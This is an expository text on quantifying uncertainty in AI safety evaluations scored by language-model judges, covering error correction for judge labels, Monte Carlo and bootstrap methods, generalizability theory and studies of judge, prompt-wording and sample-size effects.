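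The denominator is Youden's J. With the judge's figures, θ = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.85, or 3.5%. In a set of 1,000 responses, about 35 are unsafe. The judge flags 32 of these and about 48 of the 965 safe ones, so more than half of its 80 flags are false alarms.

The naive interval around the uncorrected 8%, from 6.3% to 9.7%, does not contain the corrected rate. Evaluators can first estimate the corrected rate's uncertainty with the law of propagation from the last section. The sensitivity coefficients (unrelated to the judge's sensitivity) are 1/J for the flag rate, (1 − θ)/J for the specificity and −θ/J for the sensitivity.

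| Input | Estimate | Standard error | Coefficient | Contribution | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 8% | 0.86 points | 1.18 | 1.01 points | 25% |
| Specificity | 95% | 1.54 points | 1.13 | 1.75 points | 74% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 4.24 points | −0.04 | 0.18 points | 1% |

The total standard error is √(1.01² + 1.75² + 0.18²), or 2.0 points, and about 75% of the variance comes from the calibration set. The sensitivity is the least certain of the three inputs, but it hardly affects the result because the judge has few unsafe responses to miss. Simulation gives the same ranking. Freezing the specificity halves the standard deviation to 1.0 points, while freezing the sensitivity makes no visible difference.

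If the evaluators collect 10,000 responses and the judge again flags 8%, the standard error falls only to 1.8 points, and 97% of the variance comes from calibration. Labelling another 200 safe responses by hand would reduce the standard error more. If the judge labels 380 of the resulting 400 safe calibration cases correctly, the standard error for the original 1,000 responses is 1.6 points.

### Negative unsafe rates

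With a standard error of 2.0 points, the usual symmetric interval runs from −0.4% to 7.5%, but an unsafe rate cannot be negative. The law of propagation gives only a standard error, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors does not keep the interval within the possible values.

For the simulation, the evaluators can use the counts as the parameters of three beta distributions. They draw the flag rate from beta(80, 920), the specificity from beta(190, 10) and the sensitivity from beta(45, 5), and put each set of three values into the formula. The central 95% of the results runs from −0.9% to 7.1%. The interval is no longer symmetric about 3.5%, because the distribution of the false-alarm rate has a longer tail towards high values. The interval still includes negative rates, and its lower end is further below zero than before.

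About 5% of the draws give a negative rate because the judge's false-alarm rate is higher than the flag rate, for instance 9% and 8%. Such a combination cannot hold in the long run. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) shows for medical tests that, when J is positive, the probability of a positive result must lie between the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity.

One remedy is to count every negative result as zero, which gives an interval from 0% to 7.1%. Another is to discard the draws that produce them, which gives an interval from 0.5% to 7.2% and raises the median from 3.6% to 3.8%. The R package episensr, used for bias analysis, discards draws that lead to negative or zero counts.

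The discarded draws are those with a high false-alarm rate, so the judge in the remaining draws is somewhat better on average than the calibration set suggested. In effect, the evaluators have used the flag rate as evidence about the judge, because a judge that flags only 8% of all responses can hardly flag more than 8% of the safe ones. A Bayesian model that starts with all true rates equally likely gives nearly the same answer.

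But an interval built this way can never include zero, even for a model that gives no unsafe responses. Evaluators who discard draws should therefore report the share they discarded. Discarding 5% is harmless. If they discarded 40%, the judge probably raised false alarms less often on the test responses than on the calibration set, and the calibration needs checking before anyone uses the corrected rate.

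### Drawing shared inputs once

Step 3 of the algorithm is easy to get wrong in code. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is an average over items, in which each label yᵢ (1 if flagged, 0 if not) contributes (yᵢ + specificity − 1)/J. A program that loops over the items may therefore draw a new specificity and sensitivity for each one by mistake. With 1,000 items, the draws that are too high then largely cancel those that are too low, and the uncertainty from specificity falls from 1.75 points to 1.75/√1,000, or 0.06 points.

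| Responses | Standard error, error rates drawn once per simulated evaluation | Standard error, error rates redrawn for every item |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 100,000 | 1.8 points | 0.1 points |

The last column shows what the evaluators would get if they knew the judge's error rates exactly. The program runs without errors and the estimate is still about 3.5%, so the only sign of the mistake in the output is that the interval keeps shrinking as responses are added. The judge's specificity is unknown but the same for every response, so the simulation must hold it constant across responses.

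If an error affects only one group of items, each group needs its own draw. For example, if the judge is worse on role-play requests, a program can draw one specificity for those and another for the rest. If a judge that is lenient on role-play tends to be lenient elsewhere too, the two draws should be correlated. Since version 2.0.0, episensr has let users set correlations between input distributions.

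The uncertainty in a comparison between two models depends on whether each simulated evaluation draws the judge's error rates once for both models or separately for each. Suppose the judge also flags 120 of 1,000 responses from a second model. Its corrected rate is 8.2%, 4.7 points higher than the first model's 3.5%. With a shared draw, the difference has a standard error of 1.6 points and is clearly above zero. With separate draws, the standard error is 2.9 points and the difference could be due to chance. The shared draw is correct provided that the judge errs equally often on both models, which evaluators cannot assume.

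### Labels that models produced

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used this kind of simulation on police records to estimate how many incidents in one part of a UK police force involved mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, small enough to run inside a secure research environment, labelled 3,850 text segments from 2,977 incident logs. It labelled each segment five times for each of the four problems, and the researchers combined the five labels into "no evidence", "uncertain" or "strong evidence". People then reviewed 250 segments.

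In each of the simulation's 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 250 reviewed segments with replacement and calculated how often human reviewers changed each of the model's labels to each other label. They applied these probabilities to all 3,850 segments, so each round used one set of error rates for the whole collection, as step 3 requires. They then combined the segments into incidents, counting an incident as showing evidence if any of its segments did. This rule is simple to program but awkward to differentiate.

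| Incidents with any evidence of | Model's labels | After correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

None of the four intervals contains the uncorrected figure. For homelessness, the model flagged more than three times as many incidents as the corrected estimate. It tended to treat any mention of someone being away from home, such as a stay in a hotel or hospital, as a sign of homelessness.

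Relins and Birks estimate how often a segment with a given label is truly positive, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula starts from how often a truly positive segment gets the label. Like precision, Relins and Birks's probabilities depend on how common each problem is, so another police force could not reuse them without new reviews.

The reviewed segments were also not a random sample. The researchers chose 40 that the model had unanimously cleared of all four problems and picked most of the others because the model had found something in them. A segment picked because it mentioned alcohol could therefore be used to check the "no evidence" label for mental ill health. Reviewers found 5 mistakes among 131 such labels. Applying that rate to the 2,101 incidents the model had cleared adds about 80 incidents to the simulation, or 2.7 percentage points of the 22.9%. That is too many if missed signs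 of mental illness are more common in logs that mention alcohol or drugs. The interval does not cover that possibility, because every round of the simulation draws from the same 250 segments.

Homelessness has the opposite problem. The reviewers agreed with all 171 of the "no evidence" labels they checked. Resampling 171 correct labels never produces an incorrect one, so every round of the simulation sets the model's miss rate to zero. But a miss rate of 1.7% would produce 171 correct labels out of 171 about 5% of the time. At that rate, the model would have missed homelessness in about 47 of the 2,687 incidents it cleared, which would add 1.6 percentage points to an estimate of 2.9%. Drawing the miss rate from a beta distribution, with one added to each of the correct and incorrect counts, would have allowed for misses.

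Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, corrected for a language-model judge's errors in a test closer to a safety evaluation. Their benchmark measures how often 17 models express authoritarian attitudes. In one part, the models respond in their own words to statements from psychological questionnaires, and three judge models from different regions rate the answers. An answer counts as authoritarian only if all three judges rate it so. The researchers then apply the adjusted count method, which is the Rogan–Gladen formula written with true and false positive rates.

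They resample the test results and the human-annotated calibration data together, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the judges' error rates. The estimand determines what they resample in the test results. For the questionnaires, they keep the statements fixed and resample repeated runs, because earlier research had validated each set of statements as a complete measure of the attitude. For the separate set of realistic writing tasks, they resample the tasks, because these are only a selection of what users might ask.

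The resulting intervals for the free-text questionnaire answers are very wide:

| Model | Authoritarian responses, corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 11.0–42.4% |
| GPT5 Mini | 22.5% | 11.4–46.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.4% | 34.4–100% |
| GigaChat 20B-A3B | 79.0% | 51.6–100% |

For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT5 Mini, the lower end is about half the estimate and the upper end about double, because the formula divides by J, which is uncertain. If J could plausibly be half or twice its estimated value, the corrected rate could be twice or half its own. Requiring three judges to agree probably made J smaller and less certain, since a single dissenting judge can cause an authoritarian answer to be missed.

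The widths of the intervals are of little use for ranking the models. Grok's interval overlaps with Claude Haiku's, but both depend on the same calibration data, so comparing the two models requires calculating the difference between their results within each round of resampling and using the distribution of those differences.

### When two systems make the same mistakes

Evaluators also use labels from language models to test other classifiers. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this for medical imaging in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. A language model reads radiology reports and labels each case as diseased or healthy, and researchers treat these labels as the truth when they test a diagnostic model on the images. Labeling errors can also affect tests of a filter that blocks unsafe responses if a language-model judge supplies the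 labels.

In one of their examples, 3,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease. The language model correctly labels 90% of the diseased cases and 90% of the healthy ones, and the diagnostic model correctly labels 80% of each. The language model therefore marks 3,400 cases as positive, 2,700 correctly and 700 wrongly. The diagnostic model's apparent sensitivity is the share of these 3,400 that it also marks as positive, which depends on whether the two models err on the same cases.

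| Mistakes of the two models | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Coincide as often as possible | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| Independent | 67.6% | 77.3% |
| Coincide as rarely as possible | 61.8% | 74.2% |

Both true values are 80%. In the most favourable case, the diagnostic model finds 2,400 of the 2,700 correctly labelled positives and repeats all 700 of the language model's false alarms, which gives 3,100 out of 3,400, or 91.2%. Chavoshi and colleagues report 81.6% and 95.2% for this case. Those figures result from dividing by the diagnostic model's own positives and negatives, which contradicts the definitions in their methods section. Their figures for the least favourable case are correct.

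Their Monte Carlo trials generate the two models' mistakes independently, given the true state of each patient. In this example the results would therefore cluster around 67.6%, with a standard deviation of less than one point, whether there were 5,000 trials or 5 million. Independence is doubtful in practice. A faint shadow on an X-ray may mislead the diagnostic model and also lead the radiologist to write "possible pneumonia", which the language model may then misread. With enough overlap, the diagnostic model would look better than it is, whereas the trials suggest that it always looks worse. Evaluators who have no data on the overlap can treat it as another uncertain input and draw a value for it once per simulated evaluation.

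The study also found that false positives in the labels cause the most error when the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 10%, a perfect diagnostic model appears to have a sensitivity of only 53% if the labels have a specificity of 90%, because almost half of the patients labeled positive are healthy. (The abstract gives this result for a specificity of 95%, but the correct sensitivity in that case is 69%.) Unsafe responses are often rarer than 10%, so a filter that blocks all of them could score even lower against a judge with the same specificity.

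### Bootstrap and hierarchical models

The police study and *AuAu* both use the bootstrap, a form of Monte Carlo propagation that draws new samples with replacement from the data, so that the data themselves serve as the input distributions. In the worked example, resampling the 200 safe calibration cases gives the specificity a standard deviation of 1.5 points, almost the same as the beta distribution gives. The bootstrap doesn't require choosing a distribution, and it keeps any dependence within a resampled unit. But it cannot produce a kind of error that is absent from the data, as with the 171 correct labels, and it cannot capture the effect of a template that the evaluators never varied. They have to supply a distribution for such an effect, and they can draw from it in the same loop that resamples the data.

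Hierarchical Bayesian models estimate the error rates, the overall rate and the subgroup rates together. Gelman describes explicitly modelling how the data arose as one way to account for uncertainty more fully, with the bootstrap as an implicit alternative. A Bayesian model restricts the true rate to values between 0 and 1, so no draws have to be discarded. It also pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall average, which statisticians call partial pooling. This would help an evaluator who wants an unsafe rate for each of fifty request categories but has only twenty responses in some.

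In a joint model, however, the test data also affect the estimate of specificity. In Monte Carlo propagation, the specificity affects the corrected rate, but the test data don't affect the specificity unless evaluators discard impossible draws. Kuh and colleagues describe a case where this influence of the test data went wrong. Researchers had tested 4,799 blood donors in Melbourne for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19, and 77 were positive. On calibration samples, the test had correctly identified 97 of 102 positive cases and 797 of 800 negative cases. By the Rogan–Gladen formula, the prevalence among the donors would be 1.3%, and about 18 of the 77 positives would be false positives.

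The researchers used a hierarchical model to adjust for differences between blood donors and the general population. As they added variables such as postcode, age and sex, the estimated prevalence kept falling towards zero. To find out why, Kuh and colleagues had the model predict the prevalence among the donors themselves, which required no population adjustment, and saw the same decline. Using simulations, they traced the decline to weak prior distributions, which did little to restrict each variable's effect. With more variables, the model pooled the groups more strongly, which changed its estimate of the test's specificity and so lowered the estimated prevalence.

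A joint Bayesian model can use more information from the data, but an assumption about one part of the model can distort an estimate in another, and it took a series of simulations to find that link. Monte Carlo propagation with a separate calibration set is easier to check because evaluators can inspect the distribution of each input before it enters the formula. For a single overall rate with one judge, the two approaches should give similar answers. The Bayesian model is worth the extra effort mainly when there are many small groups or when calibration data come from several studies that disagree.

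### Assumptions, omissions and the number of draws

All these intervals depend on the choice of distributions. In the worked example, adding one imaginary case to each of the six counts, a common way to avoid zeros, moves the centre of the result from 3.5% to 3.2%. Replacing the calibration data with opinion has a larger effect. If there were no safe calibration cases and an expert put the specificity anywhere between 90% and 100%, the best estimate of specificity would still be 95%, but the standard error of the result would rise from 2.0 to 3.4 points, and a fifth of the draws would give a negative rate. JCGM holds the person who assigns the distributions responsible for the quality of the result and asks for the reasons to be recorded.

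The output accounts only for biases included as inputs. The worked example has no input for the template. If the template could shift the true rate by up to 3 points either way, as the expert in the first section thought, including it would raise the standard error from 2.0 to 2.7 points. The example also omits errors in the calibration labels. The formula treats these labels as correct, so if the annotators make the same mistakes as the judge, the estimated sensitivity and specificity are both too high.

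More draws reduce only the numerical error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. With 10,000 draws, the lower end of the interval in the worked example would vary by about 0.07 points from run to run. A million draws reduce this to 0.007 points, but the standard error of the unsafe rate remains 2.0 points.

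## Experiments that vary judge, prompt wording and model together

Monte Carlo propagation requires a distribution for every shared error. So far, the figures for the spread between judges and the effect of prompt wording have been either invented or guessed by an expert. Researchers can measure both by scoring the same items with several judges and several prompt wordings and recording how much the score changes.

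### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, every judge scores every item under every wording. With 100 items, three judges and four wordings, this takes 1,200 labels. Changing one thing at a time takes fewer labels, but it misses interactions, which are effects of a particular combination. Suppose two judges report these unsafe rates for the same responses:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
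| Judge A | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Judge B | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Average | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Someone who tests the wordings only with judge A will conclude that wording 2 raises the rate by 4 points. With judge B, the same wording lowers it by 4. The wording has no effect on average over both judges, but its interaction with the judge moves every cell by 2 points.

Generalizability theory is the standard way to analyse such data. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed it for educational tests, where a pupil's mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as the pupil. Stanford AIMS Lab describes two stages of analysis. A generalizability study (G-study) uses crossed data to estimate a variance component for each source of error and each combination of sources. A decision study (D-study) uses these components to predict the error of designs that nobody has run.

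The label for item i under wording w from judge j is

y = θ + Iᵢ + W_w + J_j + (IW)ᵢ_w + (IJ)ᵢⱼ + (WJ)_wⱼ + e

I, W and J are the separate effects of item, wording and judge, the pairs in brackets are their interactions, and e is the rest, including chance variation between repeated calls. This is a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats some effects as draws from a distribution and estimates the variance of that distribution. To estimate the judge component, for example, the software takes the variance of the judges' average scores and subtracts the part due to interactions and chance, which it estimates from the scatter inside the table. If the averages have a variance of 12 squared points and interactions and chance account for 3, the judge component is 9, a standard deviation of 3 points.

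The design also needs repeated calls. If each judge labels each item only once under each wording, an odd label could be a stable effect of that combination or random variation between calls. Repeats can also mislead. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran every combination of model, item and judge three times, but at first 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical because the service that relayed the calls had stored the earlier answers. If this had gone unnoticed, the judges would have appeared almost perfectly consistent.

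### Projecting the error of other designs

With n items, w wordings, k judges and r repeats, the variance of the average score is

Var(ȳ) = I/n + W/w + J/k + IW/(nw) + IJ/(nk) + WJ/(wk) + E/(nwkr)

where each capital letter or pair now stands for the variance component of that effect. Every component shrinks with the number of things that its name refers to. More items reduce I, IW, IJ and E. More judges reduce J, IJ, WJ and E, and more wordings reduce W, IW, WJ and E. Repeats reduce only E. With one judge and one wording, the three components without an item in them, W + J + WJ, make up the b² of the earlier formula for shared error.

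As an example, let the components in squared percentage points be I = 400, W = 1, J = 9, IW = 100, IJ = 225, WJ = 4 and E = 175. The formula then projects these standard errors:

| Items | Wordings | Judges | Repeats | Labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 3.8 points |
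| 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9,000 | 2.1 points |
| 111 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 999 | 2.9 points |

Using ten times as many items, or running ten repeats, barely reduces the standard error. The design in the last row costs about as much as the one in the first, but its standard error is a quarter smaller even though it covers only a ninth of the items.

### Messing's decomposition of a safety score

Messing calls his version of this approach "total evaluation error". He applied it to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. In the current version of his paper, whose figures differ from those in earlier versions, the variance of the average score over 141 items breaks down as follows:

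| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |
| Everything else | about 27% |

Terms that involve the judge account for 73% of the variance. Wording has almost no effect of its own, but it interacts substantially with the judge, as in the invented table with judges A and B. An evaluator with only one judge cannot separate a wording's own effect from its interaction with that judge, and has to allow for both.

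In this study and another on political ideology, the naive standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. If the errors are roughly normal, naive 95% intervals would contain the target only 44 to 64% of the time.

Messing's D-study projects that going from one wording and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Nine times as many independent labels would cut it by 67%. If leniency were the judges' only error, three judges would cut it by 42%. The projected 49% is closer to 42% than to 67% because the largest error component shrinks only with the number of judges.

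The shares in the table are for 141 items, and the judge's share rises as items are added. If everything in the table's last row shrinks as the number of items grows, the judge's share would be about 9% with 14 items and 72% with 1,410. Going from 141 to 1,410 items would lower the standard error by only about 22%, and no number of items could lower it by more than about 25%.

These shares are also much less certain than their decimal places suggest, because the study used only three judges. A variance estimated from three normally distributed values has a 95% interval from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. Applying this interval to the judge component and holding the other components fixed gives a judge share of roughly 17% to 97%. The 141 items also involve only 36 test prompts, so if responses to the same prompt are alike, the item components rest on fewer than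 141 independent observations. The study is good evidence that the choice of judge can matter a great deal on a safety test, but 43.8% is not a reliable estimate for other benchmarks.

Messing works under contract for MLCommons, which paid his salary for this study. He reports that he has investments in several AI-related companies and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind. A benchmark maker doesn't obviously gain from a finding that single-judge scores are unreliable, but the study does recommend larger and more expensive evaluations.

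### Tests against an answer key and human votes

Messing also decomposed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge because a program checks the answers against a key. He used 200 questions, four wordings, three models and eight repeats. Differences between questions were the largest source of variation, so an evaluator gains most by adding questions. Dividing a fixed number of calls according to his projections roughly halved the error of the estimated accuracy. This is stronger evidence for the method than a narrower interval would be, because the answer key is independent of the model being tested.

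The small effect of wording on MMLU depends on which wordings are included. A fifth version of the prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it ran on and were cut off. Messing excluded this version because it failed his requirement for the answer format. If he had included it and scored the cut-off responses as wrong, wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance of the score. Excluding a faulty prompt is reasonable, but anyone who used one without noticing would have an error in their score that the published share of variance does not include.

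Messing's coverage test used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Three judges scored 4,676 of these matches, each using five prompt wordings. He then drew samples of different sizes and calculated naive 95% intervals from a single judge with a single wording. Coverage was reasonable at 100 matches but only 78% at 2,000. With his own method, coverage stayed at or above 95%.

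The formula for a shared error predicts this decline. If each match counts as a win or not, coverage of 78% at 2,000 matches corresponds to a shared error with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Item sampling and the shared error would then contribute equally to the variance at around 1,300 matches. With the same shared error, coverage would be 94% at 100 matches, consistent with Messing's result, and about 49% at 10,000.

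However, the value treated as true in this test, 38.9%, was the average over the same three judges and five wordings, so an estimate that averages over all of them is bound to be close to it. The test shows that a single judge's interval misses the panel's average, but it does not show that this average is correct, because the judges may share an error.

The human votes provide an independent check on averaging. When the judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, the averaged ratings agreed with the human vote in 72.5% of matches, compared with 67.0% for a single judge. When the judges compared the two answers directly, averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%. Averaging therefore removed some error that affected the choice of winner, mainly in the rating format. Messing also reports that the projected gains in precision tracked the actual gains in agreement across four categories of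 question, with a rank correlation of 0.80. With only four categories, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in six.

A test can also give precise results while missing part of what it should measure. Messing's example is a toxicity test that omits coded hate speech.

### When the claim is a ranking

A judge that is equally lenient with every model changes all their scores but not their order. Generalizability theory therefore distinguishes absolute error, which affects a model's own score, from relative error, which affects comparisons. The 43.8% in Messing's safety study is a share of absolute error. For a ranking, the important component is the interaction between model and judge, which is how much a judge favours some models over others. This interaction was b²(1 − r) in the earlier formula for a difference between two models, and Messing notes that his decomposition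 does not capture it.

Anand designed a study around this interaction. Nine judges scored 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each, on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three benchmarks of general helpfulness and a fourth set that Anand selected because systems' scores on them differed widely. In simplified form, the reliability of the scores is

reliability = S / (S + SI/n + SJ/k + SIJ/(nk) + E/(nkr))

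S is the variance from real differences between the systems, and the other terms are the interactions of system with item and with judge, plus the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means all the observed differences are real. With one judge and unlimited items, the only error term left is SJ, the interaction of system with judge, so reliability cannot exceed S/(S + SJ). By convention, a reliability of 0.8 is good enough.

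| Item set | Smallest detectable difference, 30 items and one judge | Reliability ceiling for one judge | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 points | 0.60 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 points | 0.71 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 points | 0.79 | 2 |
| Selected items | 1.24 points | 0.75 | 2 |

The last column assumes three repeats. The selected items have the largest detectable difference but need only two judges, because the systems' scores on them are also further apart.

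None of the ceilings reaches 0.8, but the panel included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one, and a duplicate of the same model reached through another provider. Anand acknowledges that a weak judge increases disagreement, which favours the paper's argument, and prefers to draw conclusions from the six current judges. With only those six, the ceiling is 0.798 for MT-Bench and between 0.829 and 0.929 for the other three sets. A single current judge can therefore rank these systems acceptably on three of the four sets. However, the systems range from 2024 models to the newest, and models of similar quality are harder to rank. Among ten frontier models alone, real differences account for only 1.9 to 4.2% of the score variance on three of the sets.

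The scoring format made a larger difference than the choice of panel. When judges compared two systems' answers directly instead of scoring each alone, the interaction between system and judge almost disappeared, and the ceiling for a single judge rose to 0.986, although this result comes from only 11 systems. However, direct comparison introduced a position bias (a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first), so evaluators need to present both orders. Direct comparison also cannot replace a safety score, because it can show which of two models is safer but not whether either gives unsafe responses to, say, fewer than 10% of requests.

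### Fifty calls to the same judge

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) separates a judge's disagreement with itself from its disagreement with another judge. The experiment used 29 tasks, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1.

On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its own majority verdict for that pair. The instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks, with 8 of the 29 exceeding 20% for each judge, while the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. The 13.6% is the chance that a single run departs from the majority. Two single runs would differ from each other more often, in roughly a fifth of cases, because either may depart from the majority. Yagubyan's conclusion that about one evaluation in seven would change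 if someone ran it again therefore understates the instability.

Yagubyan then compared the two judges' majority verdicts, which removes most of the variation within each judge. They agreed on 22 of the 29 tasks, or 76%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.51. Repeating the calls does not resolve the disagreement on the other seven tasks, because each judge converges on its own majority verdict.

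Yagubyan expects 13.6 wrong verdicts in a benchmark of 100 questions. These errors are random and give the win rate a standard error of about 3.3 points with 100 questions and 0.33 points with 10,000. A stable difference between the judges is systematic, and more questions do not reduce it. GPT-4o-mini's answer won the majority of verdicts on 72% of tasks when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and on 59% when GPT-4.1-mini was, although with only 29 tasks this difference could be due to chance. Yagubyan attributes the 72% to a preference for the answer shown first, but the order was random across runs, and he acknowledges that the judge may have preferred its own model's writing.

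Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Verdicts on one task still split evenly. At a temperature of 1, a single call matched the judge's 50-call majority 86.6% of the time, three calls about 90% of the time, and 11 calls about 95%. For the less stable half of the tasks, reaching 90% took 15 calls.

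Yagubyan suggests up to 50 calls per item for high-stakes decisions such as releasing a model. That makes sense if a decision depends on one item, as when a judge decides whether to block a response. For an average over many items it is a poor use of calls, since repeats reduce only the E term of the variance. The sample was also deliberately difficult, because both answers in each pair were good and so hard to tell apart. A judge would presumably be more consistent when one response is plainly dangerous and the other is a refusal.

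### Models of grader behaviour

A variance component describes how much judges differ, but not which judge is lenient or towards whom. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, published a framework at the UK AI Security Institute that estimates these effects directly. It uses generalised linear models, which extend ordinary regression to outcomes such as a yes-or-no label or a grade from 1 to 10. For a graded score, the model first calculates a hidden value

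φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

and then converts it into probabilities for the grades, using cut-off points that it estimates from the data. The grader variable is +1 for an AI judge and −1 for a human, so 2β₁ is the gap between them. The model variable separates the two systems under test in the same way. One analysis can therefore estimate which system is better and how strict the judge is. The approach is Bayesian, so each coefficient comes with a distribution instead of a single value.

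Evaluators can then add terms to the equation. A grader-by-model term detects a judge that favours its own model family, an error that Anand measured and Messing's decomposition leaves out. A grader-by-item term detects judges that are strict on some questions and lenient on others. If there are several humans and several AI judges, a hierarchical version treats each grader as a draw from its group, human or AI. It estimates the difference between the groups and the spread within each, with partial pooling for graders who have few labels.

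The framework can also show why graders disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that equals 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was below zero. Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency from the fitted model and simulated the scores again. Agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement had come from consistent differences in leniency. A correction could remove these differences, whereas inconsistent grading would require more labels or clearer instructions.

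All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but provide no evidence about real judges. The paper also mentions a common convention that treats a coefficient between −0.18 and 0.18 on the log-odds scale as too small to matter in practice. This threshold would need care in a safety test. With the coding above, a coefficient of 0.18 means a gap of 0.36 between judge and human. In a yes-or-no version of the model, that gap would turn an unsafe rate of 10% into 13.7%, enough to change the outcome of a check against a 12% limit.

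*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the software for these models, which was developed at the same institute for evaluation data with a nested structure, such as repeated attempts at tasks that belong to a few broader domains. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with simpler methods on question-answering tests and on a test of agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in several steps. Methods that ignored the nesting gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between AI models. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups, took the nesting into account, but its estimates shifted with the amount and type of data. On the agent test, the hierarchical model's estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to such changes. The researchers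 implemented their hierarchical models in HiBayES, so the comparison is not an independent test of the software.

Evaluators who use regression still need a crossed design. If one judge scores only model A and another scores only model B, no statistical model can separate the judges' strictness from the quality of the models. Data from three judges also give a hierarchical model little information about other judges, so its interval for a new judge will be wide. The width depends partly on the prior distribution that the evaluators choose.

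### Judge choice against prompt wording

The studies agree most clearly that adding items does not remove the error from the choice of judge. Messing and Anand both find this, and both recommend more than one judge for ordinary scoring. In every application with a judge, Messing projects that adding judges would reduce the variance more than any other single change, followed by adding items on AILuminate and prompt wordings on Chatbot Arena. Where there is no judge, as on MMLU, the choice of items matters most. Stanford AIMS Lab also names disagreement between raters as the main source of error that evaluators can fix, but its evidence is a simulation in which the sizes of the sources were set in advance.

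Yagubyan's results do not show whether judge or wording matters more. Changing the judge altered the majority verdict on 7 of 29 tasks (24%, with an approximate 95% interval of 12 to 42%). Changing to a second wording with the same meaning altered it in 5 of 20 cases (25%, with an approximate 95% interval of 11 to 47%), and those 20 cases are only ten questions scored by two judges.

Yagubyan's 25% is compatible with Messing's finding that wording alone contributes under 0.5%, because Yagubyan counts changed verdicts on individual items and Messing measures the effect on an average. If a new wording turns 12 safe labels into unsafe ones and 12 unsafe labels into safe ones, it changes 24 labels but leaves the unsafe rate the same. Those changes belong to the interaction between item and wording, which averages out over many items.

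Two other experiments suggest that wording has a real but often modest effect. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) tested 48 judge prompts on 40 items with two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B-IT, and repeated each call four times. The effect of the prompt was above zero for both judges, including on 24 prompts with layouts and voices absent from the original set. However, an experiment with more than 66,000 calls can detect very small effects, so this result does not show that the effect is large. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treated three common prompting strategies as a sample of those in use and concluded that prompts, including their interaction with the model, contributed little variance compared with other sources.

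The measured effect of wording also depends on how much the tested wordings differ. Anand scored the same MT-Bench prompts once with a general rubric and once with the benchmark's own template, which has a 1-to-10 scale and supplies reference answers. With the template, the share of variance due to real differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. The template changes more than the phrasing, but evaluators make such choices whenever they write a judge's instructions, and a crossed design that includes only close paraphrases will not measure the effect of those choices.

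## Experiments that change the prompts or the test conditions

The crossed experiments above mostly score existing responses in different ways. Evaluators also choose the prompts, their format, and the software that sends them to the tested model. Several studies have varied these choices and measured how much the score changes.

### Too few prompts, near-copies and missing harms

Public sets of harmful prompts are small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) puts their usual size at 100 to 500 prompts and lists evaluations that used only 40 or 50. If half the attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is 42% to 58% with 150 attacks and 34% to 66% with 40. The error from using few prompts is random, so an ordinary confidence interval shows it and more prompts reduce it.

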